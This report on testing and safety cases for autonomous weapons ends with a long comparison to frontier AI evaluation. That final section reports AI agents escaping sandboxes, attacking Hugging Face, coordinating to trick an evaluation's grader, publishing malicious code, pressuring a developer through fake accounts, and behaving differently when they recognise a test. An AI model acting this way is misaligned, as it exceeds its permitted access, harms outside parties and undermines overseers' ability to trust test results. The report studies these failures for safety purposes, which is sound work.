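A first use is easier to defend if the commander picks a place where a mistake would do the least harm and arranges for someone to observe the result. If ten drones hunt soldiers without a communications link or an observer, the commander takes nearly all the risk of an experiment but learns little from it. The drones also endanger soldiers who are trying to surrender, even if no civilians are nearby.

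### Incident records, drift and recall

Public records of these incidents are poor. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says the drone "independently selected and struck" the gas station. According to the fuller accounts, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. An engineer who relied on the OECD summary would look for a fault in target selection and miss the one in navigation. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) appeared about two years after the reported test near Chasiv Yar and calls it "confirmed", although Kyiv has not confirmed it.

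A military's own record, such as the repository in the Senate's draft defense bill, could be much better. Each entry should give the software version, the limits in force, the state of the radio link, and the targets the weapon evaluated and rejected. It should also give the evidence for what the weapon hit, and list an unknown outcome as unknown instead of counting it as a success. The record should include every launch, even the uneventful ones, because 20 errors in 500 launches would warrant a very different response from 20 in 50,000.

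Observing a random sample of strikes would reduce survivorship bias. If an army sends a second drone to watch 300 randomly chosen strikes and sees no wrongful attack, it can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful attacks in that period was below 1%. The observers must reach the difficult strikes as well as the easy ones. An army short of drones will also be reluctant to spare 300 to observe strikes.

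Drift monitoring can reveal signs that conditions have changed, even when nobody knows what the weapon hit. Suppose a munition normally abandons its search on 10% of sorties. Over 200 sorties, it would abandon about 20 searches, with a standard deviation of about four. If it abandons 35, something has probably changed, such as the weather, the enemy's camouflage or the software. But a perfect dummy tank might not trigger an alarm, because the weapon would attack it as it would a real tank.

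When the record reveals a fault, the military has to be able to withdraw the weapon. It needs to know which units have which software version, and someone outside those units needs the authority to stop the weapon's use. A munition already in the air without a communications link cannot be recalled. For other munitions, developers could make autonomous targeting expire after 30 days unless the unit installs a renewal. A unit cut off for longer would lose the function when it might need it most, so the munition should still work in a mode where an operator chooses the target.

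## Safety cases for weapons in untested conditions

Tests, simulations, operating limits and combat records each cover part of a weapon's behavior, and somebody has to judge whether together they justify fielding it. A safety case is a written argument that they do. It can show officials which conclusions depend on untested conditions, but it can't supply the missing data.

### The parts of a safety case

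A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the munition turns back before the boundary". Evidence is what engineers have observed or calculated, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. An assumption is something the argument needs but doesn't prove, for example that the wind will stay below 72 km/h.

A defeater is a doubt that would defeat a claim if it proved correct. It can concern the claim itself, the evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. A recording of the munition attacking a bus contradicts the claim that it never attacks buses. If somebody mislabeled the test images, the evidence is unreliable. If all the tests took place in clear air, the evidence may be accurate and still not support a claim about how the munition behaves in smoke.

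Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree because its large claims depend on smaller ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests that when one system depends on another, the tree should record the dependency, for instance as an assumption. If a munition is safe only while a surveillance drone is watching the roads, the tree would show how the drone's absence affects the top claim.

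Safety cases are older than autonomous weapons. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* covers their use in medicine, nuclear power, rail, and oil and gas. Some AI companies now write safety cases for their models.

### The American hazard matrix

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons expects designers to follow its main safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under the standard, analysts list the hazards, rate each one for severity and probability, and look up the combination in a matrix to find the risk level. Any accident that could kill someone is rated "catastrophic" in severity. Its risk is serious if analysts rate its probability "remote" and medium if they rate it "improbable".

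"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, which would take about three million clean trials to show. Under the standard, analysts who have no such data use verbal descriptions instead. A remote event is "unlikely, but possible", while an improbable one is so unlikely that one can assume it may never happen. The official risk level for a weapon in a crowded street could therefore depend on which phrase an analyst finds more fitting, and the matrix doesn't show the reasoning behind the rating. The standard can still be used together with a safety case, because it requires a tracking system that records how engineers verified each reduction in risk, and a good safety case also needs a list of hazards.

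The standard also defines "event risk", the risk from a particular version of a system during an event such as a test. A cleared range and a termination system can lower the event risk of a trial without lowering the risk from the same weapon in a town.

For software, analysts look at how much control it has over a hazard. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out five categories:

- Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect an error and step in to prevent an accident.
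- Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. This category includes displays that tell an operator to act immediately.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards.
- Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident.
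- Software with no safety impact neither controls such hardware nor provides safety information.

Analysts combine the category with the severity of the accident to set a "level of rigor", meaning how thoroughly engineers must analyze and check the software. If the engineers don't finish that work, the program must assign a risk level to the hazard.

These categories differ from those in the directive on autonomous weapons because they apply to each hazard rather than to the whole weapon. If a munition chooses its own targets but has an independent geofence, its software is arguably semi-autonomous for the hazard of leaving its area, since the geofence can stop it. The same software is autonomous for the hazard of attacking a bus, unless something else on board can recognize a bus. This classification is useful because it directs the most safety work to errors that nothing else will catch.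 But much of that work was designed for code that engineers can read, and reading a neural network's code reveals little about which objects it will mistake for a tank.

The standard has changed slightly since 2012. An amendment in September 2023 added a definition of civilian harm and gave mitigating that harm as an example of a requirement that programs should identify (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind the amendment called for features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Green noted in conference slides from 2023 that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning.

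A Pentagon working group later found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, said the Air Force would prepare an edition F if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. That edition doesn't appear to be out yet, since the catalog entry for GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed the amended edition E as current in mid-2026.

### British standards and York's methods

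Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), can contractually require a contractor to present a convincing and understandable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters most for an autonomous weapon. A safety case that covers a munition in storage and on a desert range may be excellent and still not support using it in a town.

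The contractor writes the safety case, but an accountable official decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The standard calls for diverse evidence, so that one error doesn't undermine the whole argument, and for engineering work that could find evidence against the system. It also states that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, and that engineers should determine whether each unexpected behavior is harmless or a sign that the system is unsafe.

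Where evidence falls short, the contractor must justify operating the system anyway and explain how to reduce the remaining risk. This is more honest than omitting the gap, but it also allows a weapon to enter service with an untested assumption in its safety case if an official accepts the rationale.

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is stricter about unfamiliar conditions. It uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. Developers must test the system throughout this domain, including at its edges, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. If they test it in a different environment from the one where troops will use it, they must analyze and mitigate the differences, much as spacecraft engineers do with exceptions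 to "test as you fly". In some applications assurance will be too difficult, and the policy forbids using AI in them.

A weapon tested only on a cleared range could hardly meet these rules for use in a town. But the policy's cover note calls many of its requirements an "aiming point", because the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet meet them should understand the risk and plan how to meet them. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's laboratory, the ministry's more detailed guidance isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how a team would demonstrate safe behavior in conditions the team didn't anticipate.

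Britain's Military Aviation Authority says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that it is not feasible to test whether AI works correctly in every foreseeable condition. The regulator recommends software that stops learning before use, and conventional safety monitors that limit what the AI can do. The notice covers software that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it is more useful for a geofence than for target recognition.

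One method it suggests is AMLAS, which the University of York developed for machine learning. AMLAS provides templates for safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence. Engineers derive the learned component's safety requirements from those of the whole system, then justify the training data, the training, the checks on the finished model and its installation. A companion method from York, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and has a separate stage for operation outside the intended context. For a munition, that stage would cover what the munition does when smoke fills a clear field.

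### A case for one loitering munition

Suppose an army wants to use a munition that finds and attacks tanks on its own over a stretch of farmland, by day, for up to ten minutes at a time. On each sortie it will pass an average of 20 civilian vehicles, two of them in smoke. No finite number of tests could show that it will never strike a non-target, so the safety case's top claim must give a maximum rate. In this example, the claim is that fewer than ten in 1,000 sorties in this area will end in a strike on a non-target.

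Four smaller claims support it. The last column shows how many wrongful strikes each one allows per 1,000 sorties.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Wrongful strikes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition stays within its area and time limit | Operating limits: an independent geofence and timer with 3,000 clean trials | The trials included the kinds of jamming it will meet | 1.0 |
| It ignores civilian vehicles in clear air | Live tests: 30,000 clean encounters, mostly on unarmed flights over real farmland | Traffic there resembles traffic in the stated area | 1.8 |
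| Once it selects a tank, it doesn't hit something else | Analysis of guidance errors | Civilian vehicles stay a minimum distance from tanks | 1.0 |
| It ignores civilian vehicles in smoke | Simulation: one error in 2,000 encounters, doubled to allow for errors in the simulator | Simulated smoke affects the software much as real smoke does (untested) | 2.0 |

The total is 5.8, which is below ten. The first row is cautious because it counts every breach of the limits as a wrongful strike. The bounds in the first two rows each have 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%.

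The safety case for untested conditions depends on the last assumption in the table, about simulated smoke. Suppose someone on the team burns an old truck on the range to check it. The fire throws up hot debris that looks like a tank's engine to an infrared camera, and the simulator had left this out. With realistic debris, the software attacks one civilian vehicle in 50. At two such encounters per sortie, that would mean about 40 wrongful strikes in 1,000 sorties, bringing the total to about 44. Even without any wrongful strikes from the other three claims, those 40 would be four times the number the top claim allows.

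A doubt weakens the case even before anyone has investigated it. Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident in each of the other three claims but only 60% confident in the one about smoke. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims hold is

0.95³ × 0.6 ≈ 51%

Raising confidence in the other three to 99% would increase this to only 58%, and no number of additional clear-air flights could raise it above 60%. The munition may still be safe, but this argument is no longer a good reason to think so.

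In a long report, the smoke assumption might take up one line in an appendix to the simulation results, while the 30,000 clean encounters get a chapter. Writing the safety case as a tree makes the assumption harder to overlook. Burning a truck to test it costs much less than running another 30,000 encounters.

### Arguing beyond the test data

If testers can't check an assumption directly, they have a few ways to argue that the weapon will be safe anyway.

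A safety case can rest on similarity. If the munition worked over farmland in one valley, it should work in the next valley, which has the same crops and roads. This is reasonable when engineers know which features affect the software, but it fails when two places look alike to people and not to the software. Shaya's vehicle classifier, which had learned to rely partly on patches of ground, shows how easily that can happen. JSP 936 warns of the same problem with synthetic data, because AI can pick up on different features than people do. Engineers can check a similarity argument by predicting the error rate in the second valley before flying there. However, an enemy who knows the test conditions will try to make the battlefield different from them.

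Physical limits hold regardless of what the software does. If a munition flies at 100 km/h and has fuel for 12 minutes, it can't travel more than 20 km in still air, even if its geofence fails and an enemy is feeding it false positions. Safety arguments based on such limits are among the strongest available, but they can fail if a number is wrong. A 50 km/h tailwind adds 10 km, and a later version may carry more fuel. More often, the limit is correct but too loose to help. A circle with a radius of 20 km can contain several towns, and a fuel limit doesn't make the munition any less likely to mistake a bus for a target within that area.

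Worst-case analysis means counting every untested condition as a failure, like the earlier bound for unsampled conditions, and checking whether the result would still be acceptable. Suppose the army moves the munition to an area where at most one sortie in 200 encounters smoke. Even if the munition attacked a civilian vehicle on every such sortie, this would add at most five wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties, for a total of about nine. The top claim would still hold, however the software handled smoke.

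This argument depends on a reliable figure for how often smoke occurs, and a battle is likely to produce more smoke than weather records would indicate. Even if the average risk is low, an army that launches 50 munitions into the same smoke on the same afternoon could get 50 wrongful strikes at once. There may be no useful worst case for escalation, because the damage also depends on how the enemy responds.

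Engineers can also add a detector that compares camera images with the training images and blocks an attack if the scene is too different. If it flagged 90% of the smoky scenes in the original example, wrongful strikes in smoke would fall from 40 to four, and the total would fall to about eight, which is low enough to support the top claim.

The calculation assumes that the detector catches scenes that fool the targeting software as often as it catches other smoky scenes. If all the mistakes happen in the 10% of smoky scenes that look familiar, the detector prevents none of them. This is a real danger, since a truck that looks exactly like a tank may look familiar to the detector. The safety case now depends on an assumption about the detector instead of one about smoke, which is an improvement only if testers can check the new assumption more easily.

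If the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary scenes, about 60% of sorties will have at least one false alarm among the 18 vehicles in clear air. These false alarms matter little if the munition just ignores the flagged vehicle and keeps searching, but a great deal if it abandons the sortie. An enemy could also light fires to keep the munition from attacking. The detector also helps only if the munition can still stop, which may not be possible in the last seconds of a dive. Runtime assurance has the same problem.

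### The Nimrod inquiry

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years,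 and that they treated the safety case as a document to finish rather than a way to test that assumption.

Hundreds of range trials without incident could easily make a team as confident in an autonomous weapon as the Nimrod's team was in its aircraft, but with less reason, since the Nimrod's team at least had decades of real flights as evidence.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that the people who operate the aircraft can understand and help to write. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to show something is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after his report. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety "White Book"*, a Defence Safety Authority now regulates safety across the armed forces and investigates accidents.

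Independent review is sensible but can fail, as it did with the Nimrod, which had an independent adviser. A reviewer also needs access to the evidence, time to read it, and the authority to reject the safety case. Under Defence Standard 00-056, any independent auditor works for the ministry instead of the contractor and gets reasonable access to the data. But the contractor's duty to provide that access applies only "if one is appointed", so the standard doesn't guarantee a review for every weapon.

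Another answer is to make people search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For each claim in the munition's case, a separate team could write down what result would disprove it and then try to produce that result. The burning truck is an example. The team should list its doubts before the tests, because people may be tempted to explain away an awkward result afterward. Counting resolved doubts can mislead, since resolving 38 out of 40 doesn't make the case 95% complete. One of the remaining two may be a serious problem, such as the smoke.

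### Evidence that safety cases work

There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. But the regulator, the emergency equipment and working practices also changed in the same period. Disasters of that size were rare even before the new rules, so their absence afterward is only modest evidence that the rules helped.

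Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, with hardly any data on whether they worked. She also warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Her criticism seems fair, although it also applies to many of the alternatives. Nobody appears to have compared accident rates for similar weapons developed with and without a safety case, and there may be too few autonomous weapons programs to do so for them.

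A military could at least test how well its reviewers catch mistakes. It could plant ten faults in a copy of an old safety case, such as an assumption that contradicts the test log, and give the copy to 20 reviewers who don't know which faults to look for. If they found an average of only four, officials would have good reason not to rely on a single reviewer's approval of the next weapon.

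## Safety testing of frontier AI models compared with weapons trials

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have much the same problem as weapons testers. They need to know whether a model would do serious harm in use, but they can't allow that harm in a test. They therefore restrict the test, which can change the result. Unlike most weapons, some of these models can also detect when they are being tested.

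### From sandbox to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages in developing and releasing a model. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Employees then use it under close monitoring, and finally customers get it, with safeguards against misuse. The company reviews the model before moving it to the next stage.

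Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

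Inside the sandbox, testers often give a model simulated tools, such as an email program that sends nothing, and invented scenarios, such as one involving a fictional company with suspicious accounts. Most of these measures have a rough counterpart on a weapons range.

| Model test | Range counterpart | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Geofence and cleared range | Real people and systems that the model could affect |
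| Simulated tools | Inert round | Real consequences, and anything the model would do in response to them |
| Invented scenario | Mock targets and a scripted opponent | Details and complications that nobody thought to write |
| Monitor that blocks actions | Safety monitor | Whatever the model would have done next |
| Release to selected users | Staged fielding | Most careless and hostile users |

Weapons ranges add safety restrictions for live tests, whereas testers of AI models often switch off a model's safeguards for cybersecurity tests. They do this because they would learn little about how well a model could attack if it refused to try. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means that the tested model differs from the released product. The sandbox must also contain any attacks that the safeguards would have prevented.

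Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its alignment science blog that the importance of a bad result in an invented scenario depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Its researchers search for setups that produce failures, so differences between models may partly reflect how well the search went. As with a search for the most confusing truck, finding a failure shows that it can happen but not how often.

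### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. A model may also do something harmful in a test because the setting looks fake, which can make it seem more dangerous than it would be in real use.

Most weapons cannot recognize a test and change their behavior in response. A heat-seeking missile reacts to heat in the same way wherever it is. But a weapon could acquire a crude form of this ability without understanding what a test is. It would need only an input that differs between the test range and combat, such as the signal from a termination system, and training that led it to act differently when that input was present. The simulated lander that learned to avoid emergency stops shows how such training can happen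 by accident.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in language models. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

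Li and colleagues then tested 12 models, including several newer ones, on 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model tested scored highest. All three companies have since released more capable models.

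These scores are less precise than they look. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not reflect how the companies' customers use the models. The identity of the model that wrote each transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers, although it should have made no difference. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on awareness than to a measure of how often awareness affects behavior.

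Companies also count how often a model's output mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows this rate rising from 20% to 80% during training. Outside testers had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. After training aimed only at capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how its work was being assessed, so this behavior can arise without developers deliberately teaching it.

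Counts of such remarks can understate or overstate a model's awareness of being tested. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and a change in wording can look like a change in awareness. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about evaluation than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's findings, most of the increase came from more frequent refusals and a different way of phrasing them.

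### How much awareness could distort a test

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, which corresponds to a score of 0.80, well within the range that Li and colleagues measured. Its rate of harmful actions is then

0.2 × 1% = 0.2% in tests

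0.8 × 1% = 0.8% in real use

About 375 passed tests in a row would normally rule out a failure rate of 0.8% at 95% confidence. But this model recognizes some tests, so it has a 47% chance of passing all 375. If it recognized every test, it would pass any number of them, just as a weapon that attacks ambulances would show no sign of it on a range without ambulances. Testers can see that a range has no ambulances more easily than they can tell whether a model has recognized a test.

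The calculation assumes the extreme case, in which the model's behavior depends entirely on whether it recognizes a test. Researchers can check for some dependence in models whose internal workings they can access. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness changed safety-related behavior. Weapons testers can do something similar by removing a suspicious input from recorded data and checking whether the software's decision changes.

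Without such experiments, an improvement can be hard to interpret. Both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. If the cause was greater awareness, the newer models might be no safer than Mythos 5 in real use.

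### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Its agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

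Three outside researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned "message board". About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and they also worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the evaluation (Greenblatt, 2026, under the same title).

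The agents' cooperation matters for statistics as well as security. Treating 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes as 1,200 independent trials would have been a serious error, because what one agent discovered could change what the others did. Weapons testers would have the same problem with a swarm whose drones share data.

The test also revealed something its designers didn't expect. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. Like the Fire Scout flight toward Washington, it was informative partly because the containment failed. If the sandbox had worked perfectly, OpenAI might have had less reason to look closely at how its agents cooperated. That is no reason to want containment to fail, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the experiment.

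OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's account of its risk management, by November frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a kind of termination system, and whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. In that time, a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover almost a kilometer, and software can send many commands.

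### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions for each exercise said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment left the connection open. Anthropic's published assessment of the incidents illustrates how hard it can be to establish what a model took to be real.

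The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. But when researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

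The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This counts against the simplest account of evaluation awareness, in which a model decides whether it is in a test and then acts accordingly. In this case, having a task to finish may have influenced the model's conclusion about whether it was in a test.

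Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Each condition might seem unremarkable alone, which is why White and Tilney tell spacecraft engineers to look for flaws that appear only in combination.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. The real rate could be lower, if the models would stop when the systems were real, or higher, if they behaved better in the simulation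 because they recognized a test.

One way around this is to test on the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in a separate evaluation, the UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The test was more realistic than a sandbox, but it exposed someone outside the test to harm. Testing which targets an armed drone attacks over a real town would also be more realistic, but the harm could be much greater.

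### Three arguments for a model's safety

AI companies' safety cases are still at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process.

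Such a case usually combines up to three arguments: that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't try.

The argument from incapability resembles a fuel limit on a munition. If a model can't write a working cyberattack even with good tools and many attempts, whether it would attempt one matters little. This argument depends less on reproducing real use in tests than the other arguments do, but testers have to draw out the model's full ability, and a model might deliberately underperform. The argument also no longer applies once a model gains the capability. OpenAI can't use it to show that Astra is safe in cybersecurity because the model has crossed the Critical threshold.

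The argument from safeguards resembles runtime assurance, because it can work even if the model behaves badly. It depends on the safeguards covering every route to harm and on testers having tried attacks as good as the real ones. Anthropic discovered a route it had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors who rated its models' answers had held about 133 million conversations without the filters against biological weapons. Better filters elsewhere would not have closed this gap. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk, but its February 2026 risk report had not covered the contractors' platforms. The company raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

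A safeguard can also fail for the same reason as the model, much as false navigation signals can defeat both a drone's controller and its monitor. Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident and found that the monitor would have missed the behavior, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught the behavior reliably, so using different kinds of monitor helps.

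The argument from trustworthiness depends most on how the model behaves in untested conditions. It holds only if good behavior in tests predicts good behavior elsewhere, including in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens this inference because the model may behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

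Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that appears in all settings, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. This last kind of misalignment is most like a weapon that fails only near water trucks. The report lists weak points in its case, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic thinks and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find.

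METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

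If METR is right, the conclusion rests mainly on an argument that will stop holding as models improve. A later model could do equally well on every alignment test and still need a much better safety case. The review is itself limited because it was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, although it did neither.

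### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models can be tested far more times than weapons can. If one test takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of a model can complete three million tests in about three weeks. If the tests are independent and none fails, that is enough to support a failure rate below one in a million. No weapons program could fire that many missiles. The advantage shrinks when a model works on long tasks. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of about 10 to 34 hours, and three million runs of 20 hours would take 10,000 copies 250 days. Running more tests also doesn't show how a model behaves in conditions that none of the tests includes.

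Testers can also restart an AI model from an earlier point in a run, which they can't do with a weapon's flight. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke off its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers restarted it from the same point many times, it stopped in only about 5% of runs, so the original run alone would have made the model look more restrained than it was. A weapon that breaks off one pursuit on a range could also do so only rarely, and testers would need many flights, or a good simulation, to find out.

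Restarting also helps to identify why a model acts. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. In unmodified restarts, it engaged the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years reduced this only to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator to zero. The model had apparently recognized that the company was real but assumed that access was permitted. A tester with only the original run might have tried to fix the wrong fault.

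AI developers can also inspect a model's internal activity, but this is still weak evidence. Anthropic's analysis only "weakly suggested" that what Claude Mythos 5 wrote differed from its internal state. Weapons developers could inspect their own neural networks the same way if they had full access to them, so the two fields differ here partly because of current practice.

Weapons are also easier to test in other respects. A munition that looks for tanks is built for one task, with a few sensors and a short list of possible actions. A general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and advising a hospital, so nobody can list everything it will do. A munition also runs out of fuel and can't copy itself. A model with network access has no comparable physical limit on where its actions take effect, so an isolation failure can cause damage far from the test.

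But a released model usually leaves a record of what people asked and what it did, which its developer can use to find failures and correct the tests, as Waymo does with its cars. An autonomous munition without a radio link may leave no record. Cheap testing and good records ease the AI companies' statistical problem, and a weapon's physical limits make the harm it can do easier to bound. Neither advantage lets testers predict how a system will behave when an adversary puts it in a situation they never considered.

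### What each field could borrow

Weapons testers could borrow the idea of measuring how recognizable a test is. They could train a classifier to distinguish sensor recordings made on a range from those made in combat, then score it as Li and colleagues scored their models. A score of 0.99 would mean that software can easily distinguish the range from combat, even if the range looks realistic to people. Testers could then blank out parts of the recordings to find which features the classifier relied on. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because it covers only what the sensors recorded and not how an enemy would react.

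Weapons testers could also run more experiments with edited recordings. If a drone's software attacks a truck in a recording, engineers can change the truck's heat, its position or the reported state of the radio link, one at a time, and see which change stops the attack. Like other replays, this works best for single decisions.

AI companies could learn more from range safety, starting with boundaries that don't depend on the system under test. For example, they could cut a model's internet connection rather than rely on telling the model it has none. Like spacecraft engineers, they could also list how each test differs from real use and what fault each difference might hide. With such a list, Anthropic might have asked what its models would do if an exercise had no permitted solution.

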